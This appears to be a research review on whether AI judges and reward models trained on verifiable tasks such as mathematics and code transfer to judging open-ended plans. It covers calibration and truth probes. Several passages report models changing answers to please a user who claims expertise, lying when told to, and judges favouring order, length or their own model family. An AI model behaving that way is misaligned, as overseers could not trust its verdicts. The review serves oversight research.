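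The team collected 15 of the hardest moves into a benchmark and tried seven ways of training on them. The largest possible gain over the untrained rule was about 48% of the ceiling. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%. The best method, which looks for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates good responses from bad ones, gained 12%, and was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15. Fine-tuning had the highest accuracy of all the methods (94%) when training and test questions came from the same domain, so a developer who chose a method by that figure would have picked one that transferred poorly.

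One of the 15 moves is very close to the subject of this report. A judge trains on mathematics and then chooses between comments from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people argue about their opinions. The team selected the 15 moves partly because ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly on all of them. The Change My View labels are somewhat suspect, though. They mark which comment received more upvotes, and an undergraduate who checked a sample agreed with only 61% of them, compared with an average of 93.8% over the seven datasets checked. A judge that assessed the arguments well could still score poorly here.

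These were 2023 models that scored responses without reasoning about them first. Most newer judges reason before giving a verdict.

### A critic trained on code

Some judges find faults and leave the verdict to a person. OpenAI trained one of these, CriticGPT, on code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew what the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique identified it. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic.

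The team wanted a method that would also work on open-ended tasks with no ground truth, so they tested the critic outside code. They ran it on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

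The two percentages describe different sets of answers, because the 24% covers only those the critic flagged. If the critic flagged one answer in ten and the reviewers were always right, it would have found 2.4 bad answers in every hundred, fewer than half of the six suggested by the check without critiques. Wrong critiques may also have persuaded the reviewers, because the critic sometimes invented bugs and, outside code, the reviewers had no reference bug to consult.

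For transfer, the more important gap is that the paper does not report how well an ordinary ChatGPT model would have criticised the same answers. Ordinary ChatGPT already caught many more inserted bugs than the human contractors did. The experiment therefore shows that a critic trained on code can be useful elsewhere, but not how much of that usefulness came from the training on code.

The same paper contains some evidence that training narrowed the critic. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on bugs that contractors had found during their ordinary work, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Practice on inserted bugs carried over only partly to ordinary ones, even though the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot, and both kinds were mostly in Python. A critic trained on proofs and programs would rarely have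 seen errors such as wrong priorities in a plan whose figures are all correct.

McAleese and colleagues also tested human verdicts against ground truth. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed the tests, and gave them 20 minutes to choose without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The team suspects this was because producing a correct solution took many attempts, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. Still, the result suggests that finding more faults does not always lead to better verdicts.

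### Mathematics and chat in one training set

Meta's J1 writes out its reasoning before choosing between two responses, and was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (*J1*, 2025) trained it on 22,000 pairs of responses, 5,000 from competition mathematics and 17,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the mathematics pairs, the worse response is one that did not reach the known answer.

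Chat requests have no answer key, so the team built pairs of responses in which the worse one was known in advance, even for questions of taste. A language model rewrote the user's request into a slightly wrong version and answered that version instead, and this answer became the worse response. The method is clever, but it teaches a judge one particular skill, which is noticing when a response answers a different request. A council could use that skill, but both of its drafts answer the right request, so the skill wouldn't help it choose between them.

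J1 did not train separate judges on mathematics alone and chat alone, so its results don't show whether the mathematics improved its judging of chat. Its tests do separate *correctness* pairs, which come from subjects with answer keys, from *preference* pairs, which come from a website where people compare chatbots and vote for the reply they like better. The table gives accuracy (%) for the larger judge before and after training, and the gains for a smaller one.

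| Test | 70B model before training | J1 70B | Gain | Gain for J1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 73.1 | 86.0 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 72.1 | 79.0 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Code | 59.6 | 66.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 62.3 | 67.3 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 61.2 | 65.9 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| All correctness pairs | 65.7 | 72.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
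| Human preferences | 65.9 | 66.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 |

The larger judge improved most on mathematics, which it had practised, and roughly half as much on the other subjects with answer keys. Its score on human preferences barely changed. With about 10,200 preference pairs, chance could shift either score by about half a point. Yet more than three-quarters of the training pairs were chat, so the judge gained least on the material most like the bulk of its training. The smaller judge gained nearly as much on preferences as on correctness, perhaps because it started only six points above random guessing.

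The reasoning that J1 learned helps explain the pattern. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 sets out criteria, writes its own reference answer, compares the two responses with that answer and rechecks their correctness. Comparing responses with its own answer is the solve-and-compare rule, which suits questions with one right answer far better than it suits transport plans.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on training as a judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B started from the same model as J1 and learned from 800,000 long reasoning transcripts, with no special training in judging. It scored 71.1% on correctness and 66.1% on preferences, close to J1 on both. J1 was far ahead only on tests that require the right verdict whichever response comes first, such as JudgeBench, where it scored 60.0% and the distilled model scored 46.0%.

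Some evidence on less verifiable questions favours J1. On RewardBench, another set of response pairs, the 70B model's score rose from 77.4% to 90.1% on difficult chat questions and from 77.6% to 91.9% on safety. But the team used RewardBench to choose between versions of the judge, so these figures are probably somewhat inflated.

### Strong on one benchmark, weak on the next

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more kinds of judgement to try to widen the range of tasks it could judge. They combined public datasets of verdicts and preferences, judgements of answers to knowledge and school mathematics questions, pairs of answers that differ in style, and general instructions. Another model wrote most of the explanations, and where the correct verdict was known, the team kept only explanations that reached it.

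The larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored higher than the model it was trained from on two of four benchmarks. It gained 5.6 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and 7.0 on RewardBench. It lost 2.0 points on RMB and 0.8 on JudgerBenchV2, the team's own collection of real users' questions.

The smaller judge improved on all four, and on JudgeBench it went from 23% to 63%. Random guessing would score 50%, so poor judgement alone can't explain the 23%. The untrained model was probably failing to give verdicts in a usable form, or changing them with the order of the responses. A rival team later tested the same two models on JudgeBench and reported 57.7% before training and 63.4% after, a gain of 6 points instead of 40. That team reported "parsed accuracy", which presumably leaves out verdicts that a program couldn't read.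 Learning to state a verdict clearly is useful, but it isn't the skill the council hopes will transfer.

The rival figures come from *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared judge-specialised models with general ones. Some of its results (accuracy, %) are below.

| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
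| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Specialised | 55.8 | 88.4 | 69.2 |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | Specialised | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Specialised | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 |

The specialised judges look clearly better than Llama on RewardBench, but not in the other two columns. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and isn't swayed by differences in style. On it, the two 70B specialists score about a point above Llama and more than ten points below a general reasoning model. This fits the claim by Zhang and colleagues that many judges have overfitted to RewardBench.

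Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the models compared with J1, had even more uneven results. This reward model, trained on 80,000 preference pairs, picked the correct program 69.1% of the time. It picked the correct solution 46.2% of the time in competition mathematics and 44.7% in graduate science, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

Qian and colleagues had an interest in the specialists' failures because they were presenting a judge of their own. They trained it on transcripts of several strong models discussing which of two chat replies was better, and it beat every judge in the table on all three benchmarks. The main comparison omits the untrained version of the same model, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed. To address uneven performance, they train the judge a little further on each new domain, using 200 to 500 labelled pairs. This added 3.5 points on JudgeBench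 and about 2 on each of the others. The method is practical where someone can supply the labels, but it replaces transfer with a small amount of supervision in the target domain.

### An unfamiliar format and more capable writers

A judge may fail to carry a skill over even to the same task in a different format. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Wu, Kan and colleagues at Meta trained image judges on six datasets. Each training question showed one picture and asked for a yes or no answer on whether it matched its caption, was safe or was of good quality. The test showed the judges two pictures and asked which matched the caption better or was safer.

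One judge learned to reproduce the labels through supervised training. Another learned through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reasoning in writing and then reaching the right verdict. The table gives their scores on safety and matching as macro-F1, which averages performance over the two verdicts so that a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one.

| Judge | Safety, familiar format | Safety, two pictures | Matching, two pictures |
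|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Supervised training | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

In the familiar format, the supervised judge was the best of the three at safety, but with two pictures it scored almost 24 points below the untrained model. The reinforcement-trained judge kept most of its gain on safety but finished only 1.2 points above the untrained model on matching.

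Wu and colleagues conclude that a judge trained with supervision memorises the form of the question, while one trained with reinforcement learning learns the logic of judging. But the two judges differed in more than training method, because only the reinforcement-trained one learned to write out its reasoning. A supervised judge trained on good written reasoning might have handled the new layout too. Both kinds of task were also in the training data, so the experiment shows that the skill survives a new layout, but not whether it would survive a new subject.

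In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on new responses without changing the kind of question. They trained the judges on weaker models' solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems, then had them judge stronger models' solutions. The weaker models solved about 25% of problems on any one attempt, and the stronger models about 45%.

Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of starting model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Some of the drop may only be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see. A second comparison controls for this by testing all the judges on the stronger models' solutions. Judges trained on such solutions beat those trained on weaker models' solutions in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so out-of-date training did reduce accuracy. All the judges also did somewhat worse on problems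 that had not appeared in training than on familiar problems with new solutions.

These losses are much smaller than those from new subjects, but they occur within mathematics, where what counts as a correct verdict stays the same. Singh and colleagues recommend updating judges with solutions from current models, which is easy when there is an answer key but not for the council's plans, which have none.

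### Cues that decide verdicts

A judge that has no good way to tell two responses apart still has to choose, and it may rely on features unrelated to quality. Order is the easiest of these to measure, because a researcher can swap the responses and see whether the verdict changes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from open models of four families and found that 55.4% reversed after a swap. A judge choosing at random would reverse half the time, so the higher rate means that position, and not only noise, was affecting the verdicts.

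Better judges change their verdicts less often when the two responses swap places, but they still do so fairly often. J1's larger version did so on 21.9% of correctness pairs, even though its developers had trained it on both orders. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave consistent verdicts on 88.5% of RewardBench pairs but only 68.9% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. It chose correctly in both orders on only 46.9% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 63.1%. Position apparently affects verdicts more when quality is harder to assess, so order effects measured on easy verifiable questions would understate the effects on transport plans.

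Judges also favour answers from their own model family. A family's judges may rate its answers highly just because the answers are good, so Awuni and colleagues held the family that wrote the answers fixed and compared how different judges rated them. Judges from the writer's family were 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more favourable. This preference was closely related to how likely the judge itself would have been to write the text. Including that likelihood in the analysis shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, though the team regards this as a description, not proof of a cause. The finding resembles the 2023 reward models' preference for predictable responses, and it supports the earlier worry about a judge that shares the drafting system's preferences.

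Clymer and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models used length as a shortcut, often ranking incorrect responses above correct ones because they were longer, even at 175 billion parameters. Their own move from short to long responses was one of the 15 shifts that ordinary fine-tuning handled badly. McAleese and colleagues found a related pattern in critiques. Those with more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain invented ones. A judge that counted such claims would favour the vaguer of the council's drafts.

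Order bias is fairly easy to correct, since a developer can present both orders and reward the judge only when its verdict is right in both. J1 reports that this reward cut reversals on correctness pairs from 36.8% to 28.7% in the smaller model. J1 also trains a version that scores each response separately, which removes order bias but allows ties. Length bias is harder to correct because length is sometimes a sign of quality. A three-page ten-year plan is probably worse than a three-hundred-page one, but nobody has the labels that would show a judge when longer stops being better.

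A developer can only correct for a cue that someone has thought to test. Researchers found the cues above because they knew the right verdict, or at least knew that swapping two answers should not change it. Swapping also works for unverifiable questions, so it is one of the few tests the council could run on its own plans.

### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Most of these judges are trained only on whether their verdict matches a label, so a correct verdict earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad. CompassJudger-2 and JudgePanel also train on explanations, but their developers selected these by checking the final verdict, so the same problem remains.

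In one JudgePanel example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both responses multiply and answer 16 hours, but the shirts dry side by side and need only 4. One model on the panel prefers the second response because it is clearer. Another calls a tie because both are wrong, and a third calls a tie because both are equally good if drying time grows with the number of shirts. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep either of the last two explanations, though only the model that called both responses wrong understood the question.

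Such cases can be common. Suppose a model knows which response is better on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of them, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. If a developer trains the next judge on every explanation that comes with a correct verdict, one in four of those explanations will justify a guess. The next judge would learn to write convincing reasons for verdicts that it has no grounds for. This does little harm in mathematics, where answer keys eventually expose the guesses, but when the judge assesses a plan, the council would read its explanation as evidence.

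OpenAI's experiment with inserted bugs comes closer to testing a judge's reasons, because a critique gets credit only if it mentions the specific bug that someone inserted. The experiment compared critics with a simpler judge, a classifier that predicts whether code has been tampered with. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So even on the same code, models could often point to the fault where the overall verdict was wrong. Verdict accuracy in mathematics is a poor guide to whether a judge can explain what is wrong with a plan.

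A similar test could be built for plans. A transport engineer could take a sound plan and insert a known flaw, such as a borrowing clause that would ruin the city if interest rates rose by two points, and the developer could check whether the judge finds it. This would provide ground truth where there is otherwise none, but only for flaws that an engineer can think of. Training on such a set may also teach a judge to miss rare flaws, as OpenAI's critic learned to overlook errors that the company's contractors seldom inserted.

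### Agreement with people who may be wrong

Tests of judges on open-ended questions usually measure agreement with human raters, who differ among themselves and miss things. OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and agreed much more when they had a description of the bug. In the preference data that JudgePanel's developers used, the verdict of a panel of strong models, which could also be a tie, matched the human label on only about 8,500 of 20,000 pairs.

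The team kept the 8,500 pairs and discarded the rest. This removed pairs on which the raters were careless, but also pairs on which the raters were right and the models wrong. A judge trained on the remaining pairs learns the human verdict only where models already agreed with it, although an overseer needs help with the cases where they disagree.

Judges can also rank differently on human preferences than on correctness. In J1's tests, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 67.1% of the time and the untrained Llama 70B model 65.9%, but on correctness GPT-4o scored 57.6% and the Llama model 65.7%. A developer choosing between them for the council would pick a different model depending on the benchmark, and neither benchmark contains anything like a plan.

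Using several models as the standard avoids paying raters but creates other problems. JudgerBenchV2, on which the larger CompassJudger-2's score fell slightly, treats the majority verdict of three strong models as correct. Two of the three, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, score only 64.4% and 61.4% on it. A panel of models also provides fewer independent votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions with 100 human annotations each. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best single member.

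Under the usual formula for correlated votes, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. When r is about 0.44, three judges count as 1.6 votes, nine count as two, and no number of judges can count as more than 2.3.

This uncertainty about the standard makes J1's flat preference score difficult to interpret. The training may have taught J1 little about what makes a chat reply good. The votes may also be so noisy that there was little left to gain, since even DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 68.0%. Or J1 may have become better at noticing errors that voters overlook, in which case some of its improvement would lower its score. Distinguishing these explanations would require chat questions whose right verdict is known independently of the votes.

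## Whether language models hold a general signal of being right

Practice on proofs can improve a judge's verdicts on transport plans only if something that helps it judge proofs also helps it judge plans. One candidate is an internal signal of correctness, which a model might develop in pretraining as it reads arguments that succeed and arguments that fail. If a model has one such signal for every subject, training on verifiable questions could teach a judge to rely on it everywhere, including on plans. If it has separate signals for algebra, remembered facts and faulty code, the same training would teach the judge to rely only on those, which wouldn't help it compare two tram lines.

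Researchers have looked for the signal in the confidence that models state and in the numbers that models compute while they read.

### Stated confidence

A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts on proofs. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and is right on 35, or 70%. It states 60% confidence on the other 50 and is right on 30, or 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points on the first half and zero on the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts, which here is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A developer could correct this judge by replacing every 90% with 70%. But that correction is based on labelled proofs, and on transport plans the judge might be right only 50% of the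 time when it states 90%.

A judge's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help the council tell which verdicts to doubt. For example, a judge that is right on 65% of pairs and states 65% every time has no calibration error, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts. To be useful, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The judge in the earlier example scores about 0.55, and changing its 90s to 70s wouldn't affect that score because the order stays the same.

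Early work on whether this skill transfers was fairly encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models on a mixture of tasks to predict whether they would answer correctly. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, report that these predictions got worse on unfamiliar tasks but still generalised decently. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, adjusted the whole model to get better estimates of its uncertainty. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues report that this method did well on a couple of new datasets, though without a systematic test. Both studies had models assess their own answers, whereas a judge has to assess someone else's.

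*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested thirteen judges, most of them small open models, on answers in eight domains, including school mathematics, code, reading comprehension and summaries. The judges stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers then fitted a correction to a judge's probabilities in one domain and applied it in another, for 1,176 transfers in all. The two main corrections were temperature scaling, which uses one number to pull all the probabilities towards 50% or push them away from it, and Platt scaling, which adds a second number that shifts them all up or down.

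The table covers the 448 transfers by the eight main judges. Its error column gives the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

| Correction | Error in the new domain | Share of transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt, fitted on one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
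| Temperature, fitted on all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Drawing on seven domains seems to help a good deal, but most of the improvement may have come from pulling extreme confidence figures towards the middle, which requires no knowledge of when a judge is right. A judge that stated 50% for every answer would have a squared error of exactly 0.25. The uncorrected judges were so overconfident that they did much worse than this, and the best borrowed correction only matched it. The improvement may therefore support broad training less than it seems to.

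Stronger judges were less overconfident before correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with an error of 0.232. A Platt correction fitted on another domain raised that error by 0.052, while one fitted on 16 answers from the new domain lowered it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab treat this result as suggestive because it comes from only one judge.

They also checked whether a developer could use the accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of correct answers in the two domains, to tell in advance which corrections would fail. For example, a correction fitted on mathematics looks risky if 80% of the mathematics answers are correct but only half of the legal ones. The gap correlated only weakly with the result of Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

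An example from their proofs shows why the accuracy gap can mislead. A judge gives half the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half 25%. These figures are accurate in the first domain but reversed in the second, where the answers rated 75% are correct 25% of the time and those rated 25% are correct 75% of the time. Half the answers are correct in each domain, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

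Afrin and Shihab used the gap to build a formal test that can prove a correction has failed. The test was sound, but in simulations with 1,024 labelled answers from the new domain, it detected only 13% of the harmful corrections. A developer with even 16 such labels would do better to fit a new correction, but the council has no labels for its plans.

### Knowing when to pass a question on

If the council sends its judge's doubtful verdicts to human reviewers, the judge's confidence only needs to rank right verdicts above wrong ones, not give accurate probabilities. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, tested whether models can learn this ordering in one subject and keep it in others. Their models answered questions and stated their confidence, and the team compared three kinds of reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)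 rewards correct answers and ignores confidence. A second method adds a penalty for poorly calibrated confidence. Their own method ranks a batch of answers by confidence, then gives larger rewards for correct answers near the top and larger penalties for wrong ones there.

The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on the quarter of questions it was most confident about, after training on mathematics. The base model has 7 billion parameters. The other subjects are general knowledge, graduate science, common sense and questions that combine several facts.

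| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 51.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 70.7 | 43.9 |
| Penalty for poor calibration added | 75.5 | 53.8 |
| Rewards weighted by confidence ranking | 78.4 | 56.3 |

Training on correct answers alone made the model better at mathematics but worse at choosing which questions to answer in other subjects. Its accuracy in those subjects was 46.4% on the tenth of questions it was most confident about and 46.7% on the most confident half, so greater confidence did not mean greater accuracy. In a related test, models trained this way on questions that combine several facts stated an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong.

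Ranking rewards did transfer, but the gain was about 5 points in other subjects, compared with 17 in mathematics. The transfer also depended on the details of training. When the team trained on questions that combine several facts and ranked confidence within smaller batches, the model's confidence in other subjects became a worse guide to whether its answers were right than the untrained model's.

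The team then tested the models trained on those questions on medical exams, where a model had to reach 75% accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. The ranking method reached 78.9% and the calibration method 72.2%, but they answered only 3.0% and 1.4% of about 1,270 test questions. They got roughly 30 of 38 and 13 of 18 right, so one more correct answer among its 18 would have put the calibration method above 75% too. Luo and colleagues add that their method needs answers a program can check, so it doesn't cover open-ended work.

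### Probes for truth

A model has to learn to report its confidence, so it might have a good internal signal of whether it is right but report it badly. Researchers look for such a signal with probes. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total predicts that the sentence is true. Researchers choose the weights using statements already labelled true or false. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and if the same direction works on many subjects, that is evidence that the model represents truth in much the same way in all of them.

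Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that probes trained on statements about several subjects could pick out true statements about another. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along a straight line inside models, but their probes did less well on unfamiliar datasets. Adding negated statements to the training data helped, but the probes still did less well on those datasets.

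A high probe score doesn't always show that the model has a signal of truth, because the wording of the statements may reveal the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares each probe's score with a floor, the score a classifier could reach from the text alone. For example, if the false statements in a dataset contained rarer words, a simple word count might score 0.70, and a probe score of 0.72 would show very little. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies this way, one of them about truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

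A probe can also learn a shortcut. Suppose one is trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and it learns only to detect whether the first number is bigger. It would judge all of those statements correctly but get every "smaller than" statement wrong, which is far worse than guessing.

Negation causes similar trouble. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy when the test statements contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argued in *Truth Is Universal* that this happens because truth occupies two dimensions inside the model. One direction tracks truth in both plain and negated statements, and the other depends on whether the statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of the two, which fails when the second direction changes. On this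 account, the model does hold a general signal, but the training data were too narrow to isolate it.

Later work suggests that even a careful developer could miss the problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers handled both plain and negated statements. A developer with labels only for plain statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to the fourth.

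*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) extends the research to fourteen small models from six families. Each category of fact had its own axis, and the arrangement of these axes was similar in all the models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. The structure is therefore not an accident of one model's training.

### One direction or many

The strongest evidence that language models hold many local signals of being right, rather than one general signal, comes from probes that predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. Azizian and colleagues trained such probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but not to or from biology or mathematics. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2025) had similarly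 tested a wide range of question sets and found that probes trained on one set failed on the others.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the angles between the probes' directions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers call these directions nearly orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term. Their activations had 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be a real overlap, though evidently not enough for a probe to work in the other subject.

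They also ran a leave-one-out test, training a probe on six datasets and testing it on the seventh. It did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh, and using a more complicated probe with 16 small networks did not help. Six datasets may be too few, though. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu et al., 2024) reported that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, but probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred reliably.

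Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile these results. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They also ran tests on lies. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and probes trained on the five types scored about 0.55 at detecting this.

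In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains a range of directions, from some that work in all domains to some that work in only one, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. If they are right, a failed transfer doesn't prove that no general signal exists, because training on one domain may not have found it.

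But a direction that fits every tested domain does not show that a model has a general signal, because the direction could combine several specific ones. Suppose one activation is high for correct mathematics and uninformative elsewhere, and another does the same for law. A probe that adds them will work in both subjects, but if a third activation tracks the quality of transport plans, the probe won't work for plans. Azizian and colleagues found some support for this possibility, because a probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. When they pushed a smaller Llama model along specific directions, its preference for correct answers to factual questions mostly increased slightly, but pushing it along the general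 direction had a slightly negative effect.

A combination of local signals can't explain all the results. A probe trained only on definitions also succeeds on ethical judgements, so it must be detecting something the two share. That shared feature could still be superficial. An AI model wrote the statements for four of the five types, which the researchers acknowledge may have introduced spurious cues. The ethical statements came from a separate, older dataset, so a shared quirk of style is less likely there.

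The probe trained on all domains needed labels in all of them. It worked on the domains where other probes failed to transfer because its training included examples from those domains. A developer with labels for mathematics, law and code can find whatever direction those subjects share, but without labels for plans, can't check whether plans share it.

Ordinary training can also make the signals less alike. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, before assistant training. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the factual types and tested on lies told to please a user scored 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. Training a judge from human preferences is broadly similar to training an assistant, so it might have a comparable effect.

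Signals of correctness learned from mathematics may transfer particularly poorly to other kinds of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks to distinguish reasoning that was recovering the right answer from reasoning that was failing. A probe trained on one task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings, so the tasks share some signal. Between logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, AUROC was mostly 0.62 to 0.75, although it was lower for causal targets. From arithmetic to the other types, it was only 0.55 to 0.60. The paper suggests that arithmetic requires many steps of computation, which leave patterns that the other tasks don't have.

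### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe that appears to detect wrong answers may only be detecting hard questions. For example, if a model solves 90% of easy programming problems and 10% of hard ones, and a test set contains equal numbers of both, a predictor that scores each program only by whether its problem is easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.90. But it would give two programs for the same problem the same score, so it could not distinguish the better one.

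In code, much of what transfers seems to be a signal of how difficult a problem is for the model. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compared six ways of predicting whether a program is correct without running it, using two models that both wrote and judged code. They trained predictors on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, and vice versa. Predictions of whether a program was correct transferred fairly well, largely because the predictors recognised problems on which the model tended to fail. The predictors had limited ability to rank several programs for the same problem. The council's two drafts answer the same question, so a signal of difficulty would not help its judge choose between them.

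Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's own verdict on a program was right, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know. No method did this reliably when the kind of programming task changed, though results were better when only the programming language changed. In one model, the team found the part of the activations that controls the verdict by copying that part from one case into another and checking that the verdict changed to match. A probe limited to this part had an AUROC 0.09 higher than the model's own confidence, but no method stood out for the second model.

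A judge may also assess an answer soundly internally but fail to express that assessment. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then whether it was incorrect. A probe trained on the first question scored 0.815 on that question but 0.650 on the second. They found that activations for the same answer under different instructions differed mainly along a few directions. Removing those directions from the probe, which took no extra labels, raised its score on the second question to 0.802. For judgements about whether a response was safe, the same step raised the score on the negated question from 0.480 to 0.891.

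The result helps interpret failed transfers. For example, an image judge that does badly because it sees two pictures instead of one may still have a good assessment of each. But Jang and colleagues changed the wording of the question and kept the kind of judgement the same. Their method helps with the part of the council's problem that comes from an unfamiliar format, but it can't help a judge that has no assessment of a plan.

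### What a probe could find in a plan

Researchers need labels both to find a probe's direction and to check it. They trained and tested all the probes described here on statements, answers or programs that somebody could mark as right or wrong. A developer could use a probe trained on mathematics to score the council's two drafts, but nobody could check whether the better draft got the higher score. It also isn't clear what the scores would mean. "The line will cost less than the bus network it replaces" is true or false, and a probe might give some evidence about which. The judgment "This is the better plan" depends on many such claims and on how much the city cares about each.

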